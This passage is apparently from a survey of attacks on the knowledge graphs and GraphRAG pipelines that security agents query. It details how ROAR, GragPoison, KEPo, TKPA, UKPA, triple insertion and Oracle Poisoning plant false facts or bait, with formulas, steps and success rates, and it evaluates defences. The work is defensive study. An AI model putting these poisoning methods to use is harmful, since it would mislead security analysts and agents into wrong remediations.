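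Xi and colleagues illustrate this with an analyst who asks how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox, a set of tools common on small networked devices, and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system handles the question in four steps:

1. It starts from the two known entities, BusyBox and denial of service. From the first it computes the region of malware that targets BusyBox, and from the second the region of malware that launches such attacks.
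2. It computes the overlap of the two regions, which lies near the malware Mirai.
3. It applies the movement for "mitigated by" to that overlap.
4. It ranks entities by their distance from the resulting position. The nearest is "reset credentials".

An attacker can change the ranking with false facts that don't state the false answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that positions have only two coordinates and that the relation "has vulnerability" means moving three units to the right. Google Chrome is at (2, 1), so a query for its vulnerabilities lands at (5, 1). The correct flaw, at (5, 1.5), is 0.5 away, and the attacker's preferred answer, at (5, 4), is 3 away.

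Now the attacker adds several false facts about Chrome, and retraining moves Chrome to (2, 3) to fit them. The query lands at (5, 3), which is 1.5 from the correct flaw but only 1 from the attacker's answer. The wrong answer now ranks first, but an investigator would find no edge connecting it to Chrome.

### How ROAR chooses its false facts

The attacker chooses a query pattern and the answer that matching queries should return. For example, the attacker might want every query about Chrome vulnerabilities to return the same wrong flaw. Xi and colleagues call this a backdoor attack because the pattern acts as a trigger. They also test an attack that aims only to stop the system from returning the correct answer.

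Much of a threat-intelligence graph comes from public sources, so an attacker can collect the same material and build a surrogate, a partial copy with its own embeddings, without access to the company's graph or trained model. In the threat-hunting test, the surrogate contained 70% of the facts in the real graph. The attacker knew which kind of embedding the target used but not its exact design or training queries.

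An edge is either in the graph or not, so the attacker cannot adjust it gradually and watch the answer improve. Positions can change gradually. ROAR therefore works backwards: it finds positions that would produce the wanted answers, then searches for facts that would push entities towards those positions. It moves only the entities in the trigger pattern and their neighbours, and tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

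loss = mean of d(q, a\*) over target queries + λ × mean of d(q, a_q) over all other queries

Here d(q, a) is the distance between the positions of query q and answer a. The attacker's answer is a\*, and a_q is the correct answer to q. The first term pulls target queries towards the wrong answer. The second penalises any movement that would spoil the answers to other queries, since widespread errors would attract attention. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to remaining unnoticed.

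ROAR then lists possible edges that run from the entities it has moved to other entities in the graph. It keeps an edge only if the surrogate already has that relation between entities of the same categories. For example, the graph already links malware to attacks it launches, so a false statement that the malware BrickerBot launches denial-of-service floods is plausible in form. ROAR scores each remaining edge by how well it fits the intended positions and selects the best 100, or about 0.01% of the number of facts in the graph.

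The backdoor attack became less effective when the number of false facts increased to 200, perhaps because ROAR scores each fact separately and the facts can interfere with one another.

### Bait evidence

ROAR's other method changes the analyst's query instead of the graph. Analysts build their queries from what they observe, so an attacker can add a behaviour to the malware for them to find. Xi and colleagues call this bait evidence. The malware does behave this way, but the added behaviour's only purpose is to mislead.

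BrickerBot, for example, targets BusyBox and permanently disables devices, and resetting credentials does not stop it. An attacker who wants the system to recommend a reset anyway searches the surrogate backwards from that answer and finds Miori, malware that runs code remotely on its victims and whose remedy is a credential reset. The attacker then makes BrickerBot run code remotely too. When the analyst adds this behaviour to the query, it moves the query towards Miori and its remedy.

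The two methods call for different defences. Someone who checks every triple against its source might find false knowledge, but would find nothing wrong when the attacker has used only bait. The analyst's observation is correct too. The mistake lies in treating all observed behaviour as equally informative about which malware is present. (An attacker who writes false entries into logs also shapes the query, but there the observation itself is false.)

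### The threat-hunting test

Xi and colleagues built a graph of 178,000 entities and 996,000 facts from CVE reports, ATT&CK and the National Vulnerability Database. They asked for the vulnerability behind an incident or for its mitigation, using queries that named Chrome as the affected product. They chose target answers that the system normally ranked low. The attacker could add up to 100 false facts and two pieces of bait per query.

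| Share of target queries | No attack | False facts | Bait | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer in top five, vulnerability queries | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Attacker's answer in top five, mitigation queries | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Correct answer in top five when the attacker only wants errors, vulnerability queries | 98% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Correct answer in top five when the attacker only wants errors, mitigation queries | 91% | 61% | 11% | 6% |

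Bait was more effective than false facts throughout, probably because the attacker tailors bait to each query, whereas the false facts have to work for all queries. Bait removed the correct answer from the top five more often (78% of vulnerability queries) than it put the attacker's answer there (63%). False facts alone did the reverse, putting the attacker's answer in the top five in 55% of vulnerability queries and removing the correct one in 28%.

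A place in the top five might not matter if the agent acts only on the first result. Xi and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of per-query scores of 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. With both methods it was 0.61 for vulnerability queries. Together with the 71%, this implies that the attacker's answer came first in at least 40% of the queries.

The attack hardly changed the results of queries that did not match its trigger. For vulnerability queries, the share with a correct answer in the top five fell by one percentage point with false facts and by less than half a point with both methods. For mitigation queries, it fell by two points in each case. A SOC that tests its system on a random sample of questions would therefore probably miss the attack.

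The attack weakened when a query combined more separate pieces of evidence, since each one constrains the answer. It grew stronger when a query followed longer chains of relations, because small errors accumulate at each step and the short trigger pattern dominates. The researchers also removed a quarter of the CVE entries to imitate flaws not yet in the graph. For mitigation queries about these missing flaws, false facts still raised the share of top-five lists containing the attacker's answer from 1% to 51%.

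The attack's success depends more on the attacker's knowledge than the headline results suggest. In threat hunting, the attack weakened considerably when the surrogate shared less than half of the real graph's facts. When the attacker also guessed the wrong kind of embedding, false facts raised the attacker's answer by only 14 percentage points on vulnerability queries, instead of 50. Both methods together still raised it by 34 points. Xi and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers between models, which is fair for the combined attack but overstated for false facts alone.

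The often-cited success rate of over 99% comes from an earlier version of the work, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021). That version mainly describes an attacker who knows the target's model, so the lower figures from 2023 are the better guide.

Even these figures don't account for much of the route from a public source to the graph. The researchers inserted false facts directly into the graph and bait into the queries, without writing a blog post or modifying working malware. A real attacker would have to publish statements that the extraction software turns into the intended triples. If the software captured only 43% of stated relationships, as in Hakim and Song's pipeline, an attacker would have to publish about 230 statements to get 100 into the graph. The merging software might also attach some of those to the wrong entity. But an attacker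 can easily repeat a statement in several posts.

### Filtering and adversarial training

Xi and colleagues tried two defences. One scores every fact in the graph by how well it fits the embeddings around it, then deletes the lowest-scoring ones before the system uses the graph. This assumes that artificial facts fit badly.

Removing the worst 10% of facts reduced the share of ordinary vulnerability queries with a correct answer in the top five from 100% to 93%, and removing 30% reduced it to 72%. Going from 10% to 30% also cut the success rate of the attack with false facts by 23 percentage points on the questions the attacker chose, but the SOC would lose 21 points of accuracy on ordinary questions without knowing whether there was an attacker. The filter was less effective against the combined attack because the bait made up for the deleted facts.

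Filtering does so much damage partly because few of the facts it deletes could be planted. It removes ten percent of this graph, or about 100,000 facts, and at most 100 facts are planted, so it deletes around 1,000 others for each planted one it could catch. The filter also scores facts with the same formula that ROAR uses to select them. The attacker's embeddings differ from the defender's, but a fact that fits well in one probably fits fairly well in the other.

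The other defence, adversarial training, teaches the system to ignore bait. For each training query, the researchers generated a version with bait and paired it with the correct answer. This made the backdoor attack less effective, especially when the training queries contained more bait than the attacker used. It worked much less well when the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a specific one, since many different errors would achieve that. It gives no protection against false facts alone, because the query in that attack contains no bait.

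A defender who faces both methods therefore needs both defences, and Xi and colleagues recommend combining several mechanisms. The loss of accuracy they measured comes from filtering. They tested attacks fixed in advance, but an attacker who knew about the filter could choose facts that pass it.

### Agents that query the graph directly

Most agents in Section 1 retrieve stored edges with exact queries. ROAR's percentages do not apply to them, because the result of an exact query depends on the edges in the graph, not on how entities are arranged in a learned space. In the simplified example, an agent that queries Chrome's vulnerabilities would still get the correct flaw despite false facts about Chrome's other relationships.

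The test's design widens this difference. Before training, Xi and colleagues removed the facts that directly answered the test queries, so the system had to infer the answers. An agent would look up those answers in a complete graph. If the graph lacked them, the agent would get an empty result, whereas the embedding system returned a guess that an attacker could influence.

Attacking exact queries is easier in one respect, because a single false triple can reach the agent if it matches the query, whereas the 100 facts in ROAR work together to move a position in embedding space. The attacker needs a good guess about what the agent will ask but doesn't need surrogate embeddings. However, the true edges remain in the graph, so the agent may receive both the false answer and the correct one and notice the conflict. This conflict doesn't arise when the false triple is about something new, such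 as the attacker's domain, because the graph has no true edge to contradict it.

ROAR's second aim, leaving other answers unchanged, takes little extra effort in a graph with exact queries, because a false edge affects only the queries whose paths include it. ROAR's rule for plausible triples also applies, because a false edge with the right types passes the same format checks whether software later embeds the graph or looks up its edges.

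Bait evidence should also work against agents that query the graph directly, although Xi and colleagues did not test this. An agent that has observed BrickerBot's extra behaviour, remote code execution, may include it in an exact query. If the graph does not link BrickerBot to that behaviour, the query excludes BrickerBot and returns another malware family or nothing. A good agent might drop one condition and try again, and the bait's success would then depend on which condition it dropped.

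Fahim and Hossain describe embedding systems as a primary consumer of threat-intelligence graphs, mainly for predicting missing links. If a SOC writes those predictions back into its graph, even an agent that uses only exact queries can retrieve an edge that ROAR's false facts helped to produce. The edge would look like an ordinary triple, and no public report would contain the statement it makes.

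## Poisoning graphs that language models build from documents

An agent may search a collection of threat reports by asking a question in plain words instead of writing an exact query. Plain retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves passages that resemble the question and gives them to a model before it answers. GraphRAG instead uses a graph that a language model has built from the reports. Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks on GraphRAG. Their results suggest that building a graph first weakens crude poisoning but also lets one well-placed falsehood affect many answers.

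### From documents to an answer

Researchers tested most of these attacks on Microsoft's version of GraphRAG, which works in six steps:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, called chunks.
2. A language model lists the entities and relations in each chunk and writes a short description of each.
3. Software merges the resulting small graphs, so that mentions of one entity in different chunks become one node.
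4. A clustering algorithm groups closely connected nodes into communities, and the model writes a summary of each community.
5. When a question arrives, software retrieves the entities, relations, summaries and chunks that seem most relevant.
6. The model answers from this material.

The fifth step has two modes. Global search, which suits broad questions, ranks communities by how well their summaries match the question. For questions about particular entities, local search selects the entities whose descriptions are closest to the question, then collects the relations attached to them. Relations that join two selected entities rank above the rest. Within both groups, relations rank higher if their entities have many other connections.

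### Why a planted answer often fails

PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on plain RAG, plants several short passages for each target question. Each passage repeats the question, so that a similarity search finds it, and then gives the wrong answer. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on about 300 questions in each of four sets: geography, medicine, cyber security and MuSiQue, a public collection of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. On the security questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 97.4% of the time against plain RAG and 68.4% against Microsoft's GraphRAG. The gap was smallest in medicine, where success fell from 69.5% to 58.9%.

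One example is the question of how to mitigate the Stuxnet malware. In the correct graph, Stuxnet is linked to a technique called DLL injection, which is linked to a remedy. An attacker plants a passage with the false claim that user training mitigates Stuxnet. During extraction, the model may leave this claim out, or may keep the accurate description instead if both versions appear together in its input. During retrieval, the claim competes with relations between well-connected entities, while "user training" is a new node with hardly any connections.

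Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, measured a larger drop. Averaged over three sets of questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 80% of the time against plain RAG, 40% against GraphRAG's local search and 11% against its global search. They add that planted instructions also tend to fail, because a command to ignore earlier instructions contains no entities or relations for the graph to store. That protection is probably incomplete, because Liang and colleagues' configuration gives half of the space for retrieved material to the original chunks, which could still carry an instruction to the model.

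### One false relation behind many answers

The same structure gives an attacker a new way to attack, because many questions depend on the same relation. Someone who asks how to detect Stuxnet and someone who asks how to mitigate it both need to know which technique it uses, so both get a wrong answer if that relation is false.

GragPoison, the attack that Liang and colleagues developed, exploits this. The attacker can add text to the documents but can't see the documents or the graph. The attack has three stages:

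1. The attacker's own language model breaks each target question into steps and guesses the relations it depends on. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats this until every question depends on a chosen relation.
2. For each chosen relation, the attacker writes text that connects the same subject to a different object of the same type. In the example, Stuxnet now uses a technique called process hollowing. To avoid an open contradiction, the text says that the malware has changed, gives a later date and offers a reason.
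3. The attacker adds supporting facts that connect the false object to other entities and to the subject. These connections raise its rank in local search and place it in the communities that the software is likely to retrieve.

With GPT-4o as the attacker's model, GragPoison produced wrong answers to 76% of the medical and geographical questions, 89% of the MuSiQue questions and 96% of the security questions. Answers to other questions did not change. These figures count any wrong answer, so they could include mistakes GraphRAG would have made anyway. But when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, the attack's success rate was still between 74% and 95%, so ordinary mistakes can't explain most of the effect.

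Increasing the number of supporting facts for each false relation from zero to three raised success by 40 to 60 percentage points, but using more than five added almost nothing. Claiming a later date also helped, especially in security, where leaving the claim out lowered success by 33 points. Liang and colleagues chose dates after the end of the model's training, so the model had no knowledge that contradicted the change. Such claims are also easy to believe in security because malware authors do change their methods.

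According to the paper's introduction, the attack uses 68% less poisoning text than PoisonedRAG, but the reduction in the paper's own results with GPT-4o is 16 to 32%. Each chosen relation was used for 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, so an attacker targeting a single question would gain little from sharing relations across questions.

Liang and colleagues also gave the attacker some help by drawing their questions from paths in the graph and telling the attacker's model that every question followed such a path. When Chen and colleagues retested GragPoison with local search, it reached 80% on MuSiQue, fairly close to the original result, but only 29% on a different set of medical questions. With global search it averaged 11%. Chen and colleagues were comparing it with their own attack, so they had some interest in a low figure, but the spread shows how much the result depends on the documents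 and the search mode.

### A false fact as an update

KEPo presents the false answer as a recent change to the true one. The attacker asks the system the target question and notes its true answer. A language model then invents an event, dated to the day of the attack, that would make the false answer true. It writes a plausible path from the true fact to this event and adds an invented background that leads up to the true fact. The finished text is a single chronological story that ends with the false answer. To attack several questions together, the attacker adds relations between the central entities of similar stories, which makes the poisoned communities larger and raises their rank.

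If a company's graph correctly records that a domain belongs to a criminal group, an attacker could publish a false history in which the group used the domain until March, the registrar seized it, and a software firm bought it. This would make the true fact look out of date without contradicting it. Melamed advises recording when each fact was true and when it entered the graph. That would not expose the lie, because the attacker chooses the dates in the story, but the date of entry could still help an investigator later.

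Chen and colleagues explain the effect with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has just read X:

perplexity = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the text, and |Y| is the text's length in tokens, the word pieces that models process. Suppose a bare false claim has 10 tokens and a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so its perplexity is 100. If a 10-token bridge with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ comes before the claim, and the model gives the claim a probability close to 1 after the bridge, the whole text has 20 tokens and a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Its perplexity is then about 3.

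This argument assumes that a good bridge is more probable than the bare claim, which is plausible but not proved mathematically. The paper's ablation test is better evidence. KEPo succeeded 63% of the time in local search on questions about stories with LightRAG, a lighter relative of GraphRAG, and 37% of the time without either part of the invented history.

On Microsoft's GraphRAG, KEPo averaged 72% success in local search and 32% in global search when it attacked one question at a time. Linking the stories added only about one point. Global search is harder to poison because a short text rarely dominates the summary of a whole community. On MuSiQue, KEPo's success rate in global search was only 10%. The model that wrote the answers made little difference to success on the story questions in LightRAG's local search, which stayed between 63% and 64% with Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Llama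 3.1.

### Editing a few words

GragPoison and KEPo both add documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker could do by changing words in documents that the system already trusts, such as a Wikipedia page. In a company, the attacker could be an intruder who uses an employee's account to edit the internal wiki.

Their targeted attack, TKPA, tries to change the answer to a chosen question. It starts from the main entity in the question and looks for the community in which a small edit would have the most influence, using this score:

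V = (1 + D)(1 + B) / log(1 + L)

D measures how many connections the entity has within the community, B measures how often the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it, and L is the length of the community's summary. The score is higher for more central entities and falls slowly as the summary gets longer. Lengthening a summary from 100 words to 1,000 lowers the score by about a third. The attacker then takes the chunks that mention the entity and its direct neighbours, and ranks them by importance in the graph, similarity to the question and emotional tone. A language model rewrites the top few.

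TKPA changed the answer as intended for 93.1% of the questions about *The Little Prince*. The average over that document and two Wikipedia pages about financial crises was 91.3%. Rewriting one chunk gave a success rate of 56%, rewriting two gave 81% and rewriting three gave 91%.

The attacker in this test knew more than the threat model implies. Wen and colleagues say the attacker has no access to the constructed graph, yet every score above comes from a graph. An attacker could build a copy from the same documents, much as ROAR does with public sources, but would need to be able to read them. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison for this reason.

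The untargeted attack, UKPA, damages the graph in general. It exploits the third step of the pipeline, which merges mentions of one entity into one node. A threat report may introduce the group Clop and then call it "the group" or "they". If an editor changes "they" to "some operators", a human reader still understands, but the extraction model may create a second entity and attach the next attack to it. UKPA has a language model propose such rewrites, extracts entities and relations from each version, and keeps the rewrite that changes them most while staying close to the original meaning. The resulting split entities resemble those that arise by accident, but the attacker chooses where they occur.

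After edits of this kind, the accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG fell from 95% to 50%, and LightRAG's fell from 90% to 45%. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to these references, reduced both only to 85%. Wen and colleagues changed 60 words in a Wikipedia page about the Russo-Ukrainian war and 32 in *The Little Prince*, by their count under 0.05% of the text.

Both headline figures need caution. Wen and colleagues wrote only 20 to 30 questions per document. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a set of 20. If there were 20 questions, the fall from 95% to 50% represents nine answers. The percentage of changed text may also be too low. The paper lists *The Little Prince* at 94,496 words, which is several times the English word count but close to the book's length in characters. If the paper counted characters as words, the true share would be several times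 larger, though still well under 1%.

The paper also reports that only 28% of the original edges remained in the graph of the war page. But a language model may extract somewhat different edges each time it processes the same text, and Wen and colleagues did not compare this loss with the differences in a second graph built from the unedited page. The fall in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the number of lost edges.

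### Adding triples to a finished graph

An attacker who can write to a graph doesn't need to poison the documents it is built from. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied systems that retrieve triples from an existing graph and give them to a language model. Their attacker can read the whole graph and add triples made of existing entities and relations, but can't delete or change anything. It knows the question but not the correct answer.

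For each question, GPT-4 generates five plausible wrong answers that exist in the graph. A second model, trained on the graph, generates paths of relations that could lead to an answer. For a question about where someone's employer has its headquarters, the path might be "works for", then "has headquarters in". The attacker follows the true path as far as the employer, then adds an edge from there to the wrong city. If the graph has no suitable path, the attacker builds one through a randomly chosen entity. The attacker can add up to four triples for each wrong answer, or 20 per question, in a neighbourhood of about 4,200 triples.

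Zhao and colleagues attacked four systems on two sets of general questions about Freebase, a large public graph. On the easier set, the F1 score fell from 70% to 38% for the worst-affected system, RoG, and from 71% to 64% for a more robust one, GCR. Adding twenty random triples made little difference. The retrieval step offered hardly any protection, since at least one planted triple reached the model for over 90% of the questions.

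How the model handled those triples mattered more. Zhao and colleagues think GCR is robust because one model proposes answers and a separate general-purpose model chooses among them. In RoG, a model trained on the graph gives the final answer. The attacker also used RoG's own model to predict the paths, which may have made RoG an especially easy target.

Because the true edges stay in the graph, RoG often listed false answers beside true ones. The share of questions for which it gave at least one correct answer fell only from 86% to 76%, but the share with exactly the right set of answers fell from 46% to 9%. One false entry would be enough to mislead an agent that reads a list of approved scanners, since the attacker needs only that entry to be accepted.

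*Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) instead attacks the auxiliary structures that GraphRAG systems build to index their graphs. Against one such system, HippoRAG 2, changing 49 of 311,419 structures gave the attack a 94% success rate on one set of general questions. Against Microsoft's GraphRAG, the attack needed 300 to 450 changes, almost 5% of a much smaller index. The number of changes is therefore a better measure of an attacker's effort than the share of data changed, which depends heavily on the size of the index.

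### What each attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know | Effort in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GragPoison | Adds text | The questions | 105 to 133 tokens per question | 76 to 96% wrong answers |
| KEPo | Adds text | The questions and the system's present answers | Little gain beyond about 100 words per text | 72% success in local search, 32% in global search |
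| TKPA | Edits existing text | The questions, the documents and a copy of the graph | 155 to 334 words per document on average | 91% success |
| UKPA | Edits existing text | The documents | 32 to 60 words per document | Accuracy down from 95% to 50% |
| Triple insertion | Adds triples to the graph | The questions and the graph | Up to 20 triples per question | F1 down by 10 to 46% of its original value |

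The results are not directly comparable because the researchers used different questions and counted success differently. The middle columns are more useful to a SOC. An outsider can publish text for a crawler to collect, so GragPoison is probably the most realistic attack on a graph of public threat reports. KEPo is slightly harder because outsiders normally can't query a company's system, though they may be able to guess its answers. The other attacks need a way into trusted documents or the graph itself.

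All of these attacks except UKPA also require the attacker to know the questions in advance. This is easier in a SOC than in a general question-answering service because agents investigate similar alerts in similar ways. An attacker who plans to use a certain domain or piece of malware also knows what the agent will ask about.

Most of these tests use general or medical questions. The exception is the security set by Liang and colleagues, who generated documents from ATT&CK and obtained a graph of 2,500 entities and 986 relations. GragPoison had its highest success rate on this set, so the danger extends to security knowledge. But the graph contains only malware, techniques, detection methods and remedies, with no machines, owners or approved addresses, and no agent acted on the answers. An agent that also checks live logs might notice that a remedy doesn't fit. None of the attacks has a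 published success rate against a working SOC.

### Filters and trust labels

Many of the defences tested in the attack papers examine the wording of a text, and these did poorly. Software can flag text with high perplexity, on the theory that machine-written poison looks unusual. For poison written by GPT-4o, Liang and colleagues found this no better than guessing. For poison written by a smaller Llama model, a filter that caught 80% of it would also have rejected 60% of the clean text. Wen and colleagues asked language models to recognise edited chunks, and got F1 scores of 0.13 at best.

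Three defences each reduced KEPo's effectiveness by less than one percentage point. One rewords the user's question, one tells the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and one removes text that looks like an instruction. The last two were unlikely to work because KEPo plants only false facts, not instructions. Rewording fails because the new question still leads to the same entities and relations.

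Liang and colleagues also let the model use its own knowledge as well as the retrieved material, which lowered GragPoison's success by 6 points in medicine and 1 point in security. Comparing the reasoning in three answers to the same question stopped about 10% of attacks on the medical and geographical questions but had no effect on attacks on the security questions. The comparison fails when all three answers rely on the same false relation, because they then agree.

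One defence cut GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89% to 46%. The researchers attached a note to each text that gave clean sources a trust score of 5 out of 5 and questionable sources 3 out of 5. However, they knew which texts they had planted, so the result shows how much labels can help when they are correct. A SOC would have to score an unknown blog before knowing whether it was trustworthy, and an edit to a trusted page would inherit the page's high score.

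A company could look for edits of that kind by keeping the earlier version of each document and comparing it with the new one. This would show every changed word, including the pronouns changed by UKPA, but it would also show every honest correction. It can't help if the attacker edited the page before the company first collected it.

### Checking each step of the answer

Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, accept that some poison will enter the graph and try to remove it after retrieval, before the model answers. Their system, HoG-GRAG, splits a multi-step question into an ordered series of smaller ones and checks the retrieved part of the graph at each step for inconsistencies that poisoning could cause. If it finds one, it removes the suspect entities and relations and adds only as much missing evidence as the step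 needs.

For the mitigation question, the model would first be asked which technique Stuxnet uses, and then what stops that technique. The first question presents it with both the true relation and the false one, which it may never compare if asked directly for a remedy. A mistake in this repair also affects only one answer and leaves the stored graph unchanged, whereas the filter that Xi and colleagues tried deleted facts for everyone.

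Noughabi and colleagues report that HoG-GRAG recovers a large fraction of the lost performance on multi-step questions across several GraphRAG configurations. Some answers are still wrong, and the questions again come from general test sets rather than a SOC. The method probably also makes each answer slower and more expensive, because a question with three steps needs three rounds of checking. The delay could matter for an agent that completes an investigation in about a minute.

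Poison is likely to be difficult to detect when it is consistent. KEPo and GragPoison both include a reason why the old fact no longer holds, so the true and false relations don't conflict. A false report about a new domain may have no competing relation. An honest report of a real change might also cause the check to remove a true relation by mistake, leaving the agent to rely on an outdated fact instead of its most recent information.

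## Changing the graph that an agent queries

An attacker who can write to a company's graph may need to change only one record. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tested this on agents that query a graph of source code. In their main test, nine language models accepted a planted security claim in every valid trial. That result depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question, and they did not test a graph of machines or accounts.

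### A definition and five preconditions

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues use "oracle" for a source whose answers an agent accepts without checking them elsewhere. Their definition starts with a graph G, made of nodes V, edges E and properties P. An agent A queries the graph through a tool protocol T and reaches the conclusion C = A(T(G)). The attacker changes the graph to

G′ = (V ∪ Vₚ, E ∪ Eₚ, P′)

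Here Vₚ and Eₚ are the planted nodes and edges, and P′ includes any altered properties. The change counts as Oracle Poisoning if A(T(G′)) differs from A(T(G)) and the agent's reasoning over G′ is internally consistent.

In the scanner case, the attacker adds a single edge, and the agent's conclusion changes from isolating the build server to closing the alert. The consistency condition distinguishes this attack from prompt injection.

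The researchers describe an attacker who can add or delete nodes and edges, but their formula covers only additions. It leaves out an intruder who deletes the real scanner's edge, for example, and none of the six attack scenarios involves a deletion. The formula also assumes that an agent always gives the same answer to the same data. Language models don't, so the researchers report a trust rate, which is the share of trials in which an agent accepts a planted false claim.

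According to Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, a system is potentially vulnerable if it meets five conditions:

1. Agents query a structured data store.
2. An attacker can write to the store, because tool connections share database credentials and nobody limits what each user may do.
3. The store does not record where individual entries came from.
4. Agents treat query results as ground truth.
5. Nothing checks the entries against the authoritative source.

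Nearly every product in Section 1 meets the first condition. The second, third and fifth depend on how a company sets up its graph, so an administrator can check them. The fourth depends on how the model behaves, which the trust rate measures.

The system under test met all five conditions. Its MCP tools connected to the database through a shared session, so any logged-in user could write to the graph. An outsider could trick such a user into running a prepared query, or compromise the software that loads data into the graph. In a cloud deployment, a program on an employee's machine may also inherit a cached access token, which leaves little difference between an insider and an outsider. All five still held when the researchers checked again after their evaluation.

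A write to the graph also attracts less scrutiny than a change to the code that the graph describes. A code change normally goes through review and leaves a history with the author's name, but the researchers' writes to the graph were not reviewed and left no such history.

Neo4j's *Structure Is Not Security* (2026), the description of a conference talk, traces an attack in which planted text passes through an extraction pipeline into an agent's graph memory. The speaker argues that the database is the wrong place to look for defences. This is compatible with the previous account, since write access is the most direct way to create a false record, but the document attacks in Section 4 can create a similar one without it.

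### Six scenarios

The target was a production graph with about 42 million nodes. It records functions and packages, the calls and dependencies between them, and where programs send their monitoring data. The researchers first used ordinary read queries to learn the graph's naming conventions and to guess what agents would ask. They then added nodes that followed those conventions, checked that queries returned them, and asked an agent questions.

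| Scenario | What the attacker plants | The agent's false conclusion | Repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| False package | A higher version and a supposed successor, both at the attacker's address | The attacker's package is the latest version | Accepted in 270 of 270, nine models |
| Hidden dependency | A malicious library two steps from an application | The library is a legitimate dependency | None reported |
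| Invented sanitiser | A function that supposedly makes user input safe | The path is protected against a common flaw | Accepted in 269 of 269, nine models |
| Rerouted monitoring | A monitoring account that sends data to the attacker | The company is monitoring security events | None reported |
| Insecure examples | Functions with obvious flaws, presented as established patterns | The code is safe to reuse | Accepted in 0 to 20%, three models |
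| Altered properties | False safety and review fields on an existing function | Someone has fixed the flaw | Accepted in all, ten trials on each of three models |

The first five scenarios added 19 nodes in total, or 0.000045% of the graph, and the researchers deleted them all. The abstract describes six attacks on the production graph, but Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report that they modified no production data. Their evidence for altered properties therefore appears to come only from separate tests on models.

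The scenario with the invented sanitiser is the closest to a security review. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input field, and a vulnerable program passes them to the database, which executes them. A sanitiser is a function that makes the input harmless before it reaches the database. The researchers added a linked chain to the graph, running from a request handler to a sanitiser to a function that queries the database. Before the change, the agent found no handler and answered that it couldn't confirm any sanitising. Afterwards, it followed the chain and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated.

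In a follow-up, the agent also received results from searches of work records, which didn't mention the sanitiser. This lack of supporting evidence was too weak to overturn a positive record of the sanitiser. The agent kept its conclusion and explained that teams don't track every code change.

The before-and-after comparison is limited because the researchers also invented the handler. Their change turned "nothing found" into "safe", which is easier than turning "vulnerable" into "safe". A real attacker would want to make an existing handler look safe, and its true edges might show input reaching the database directly. The agent could then notice that the true edges conflict with the false ones.

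### Adding a record and altering one

Altering a property avoids that conflict, because the new value replaces the true one. In the sixth scenario, the attacker changes the fields of an existing function so that they falsely describe it as resistant to injection, compliant with guidance from OWASP (a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks), and reviewed by the security team. The node's origin is still genuine. When the researchers gave three models these properties as text, the models accepted them in all 89 valid trials. Showing the models the earlier values as well made almost no difference.

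In the scanner case, an attacker who adds the edge (10.20.4.17, belongs to, approved scanner) may leave in place the true edge from that address to the employee's laptop. If the attacker instead changes the laptop's role field to "approved scanner", nothing in that record contradicts the false role. An administrator who looks for unfamiliar nodes would miss this change.

An agent can choose an added false record over a true one if its own rule favours the false one. In the false-package scenario, the genuine package remained in the graph, but the agent correctly compared the version numbers and reported the attacker's 99.0.1 as the latest because it was higher.

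### The test on nine models

For the main test, the researchers gave each model one tool for querying the graph and asked whether the handler's path was protected against SQL injection. The prompts told the model to check the call chain in the graph and answer yes or no with a brief justification. The model called the tool, received the three false functions and answered. The researchers ran 30 trials on each of five OpenAI models, two from Anthropic and two from Google. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the claim in the other 269.

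Each of the nine models accepted in all 30 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for each model's true acceptance rate extends down to about 88%. A model with that rate would still score 30 out of 30 in 2.5% of such tests (0.884³⁰ ≈ 0.025). The combined result is good evidence that acceptance was normal under these conditions, but one of the models might still resist occasionally.

Two members of the research team sorted the answers into trusting, sceptical and mixed. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were mixed because they accepted the claim but added caveats. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues counted these six as trusting. If they are not counted as trusting, Sonnet 4.6's trust rate is 80% and the overall rate is 98% (263 of 269 answers).

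The looser count is reasonable for predicting what an agent would do next, since a "yes" with general advice attached would still close the case. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents that receive falsified tool results, describes the same pattern in some cases, where an agent voiced doubt but left the wrong answer unchanged. The strict count is better for comparing how cautious the models are.

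The test tool was a stand-in that ignored the query and always returned the same three functions, so a model that sent a second query to check the first would have received the same false evidence. To see whether this had inflated the result, the researchers repeated the evaluation with a tool that queried a live database containing the poisoned records. Eight models again accepted the claim every time, and Sonnet 4.6 again scored 80% on the strict count. The stand-in therefore doesn't explain the result, although the graph was still the model's only source.

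### A yes/no question and an open one

The wording of the question mattered far more. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the handler's security in general, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55%.

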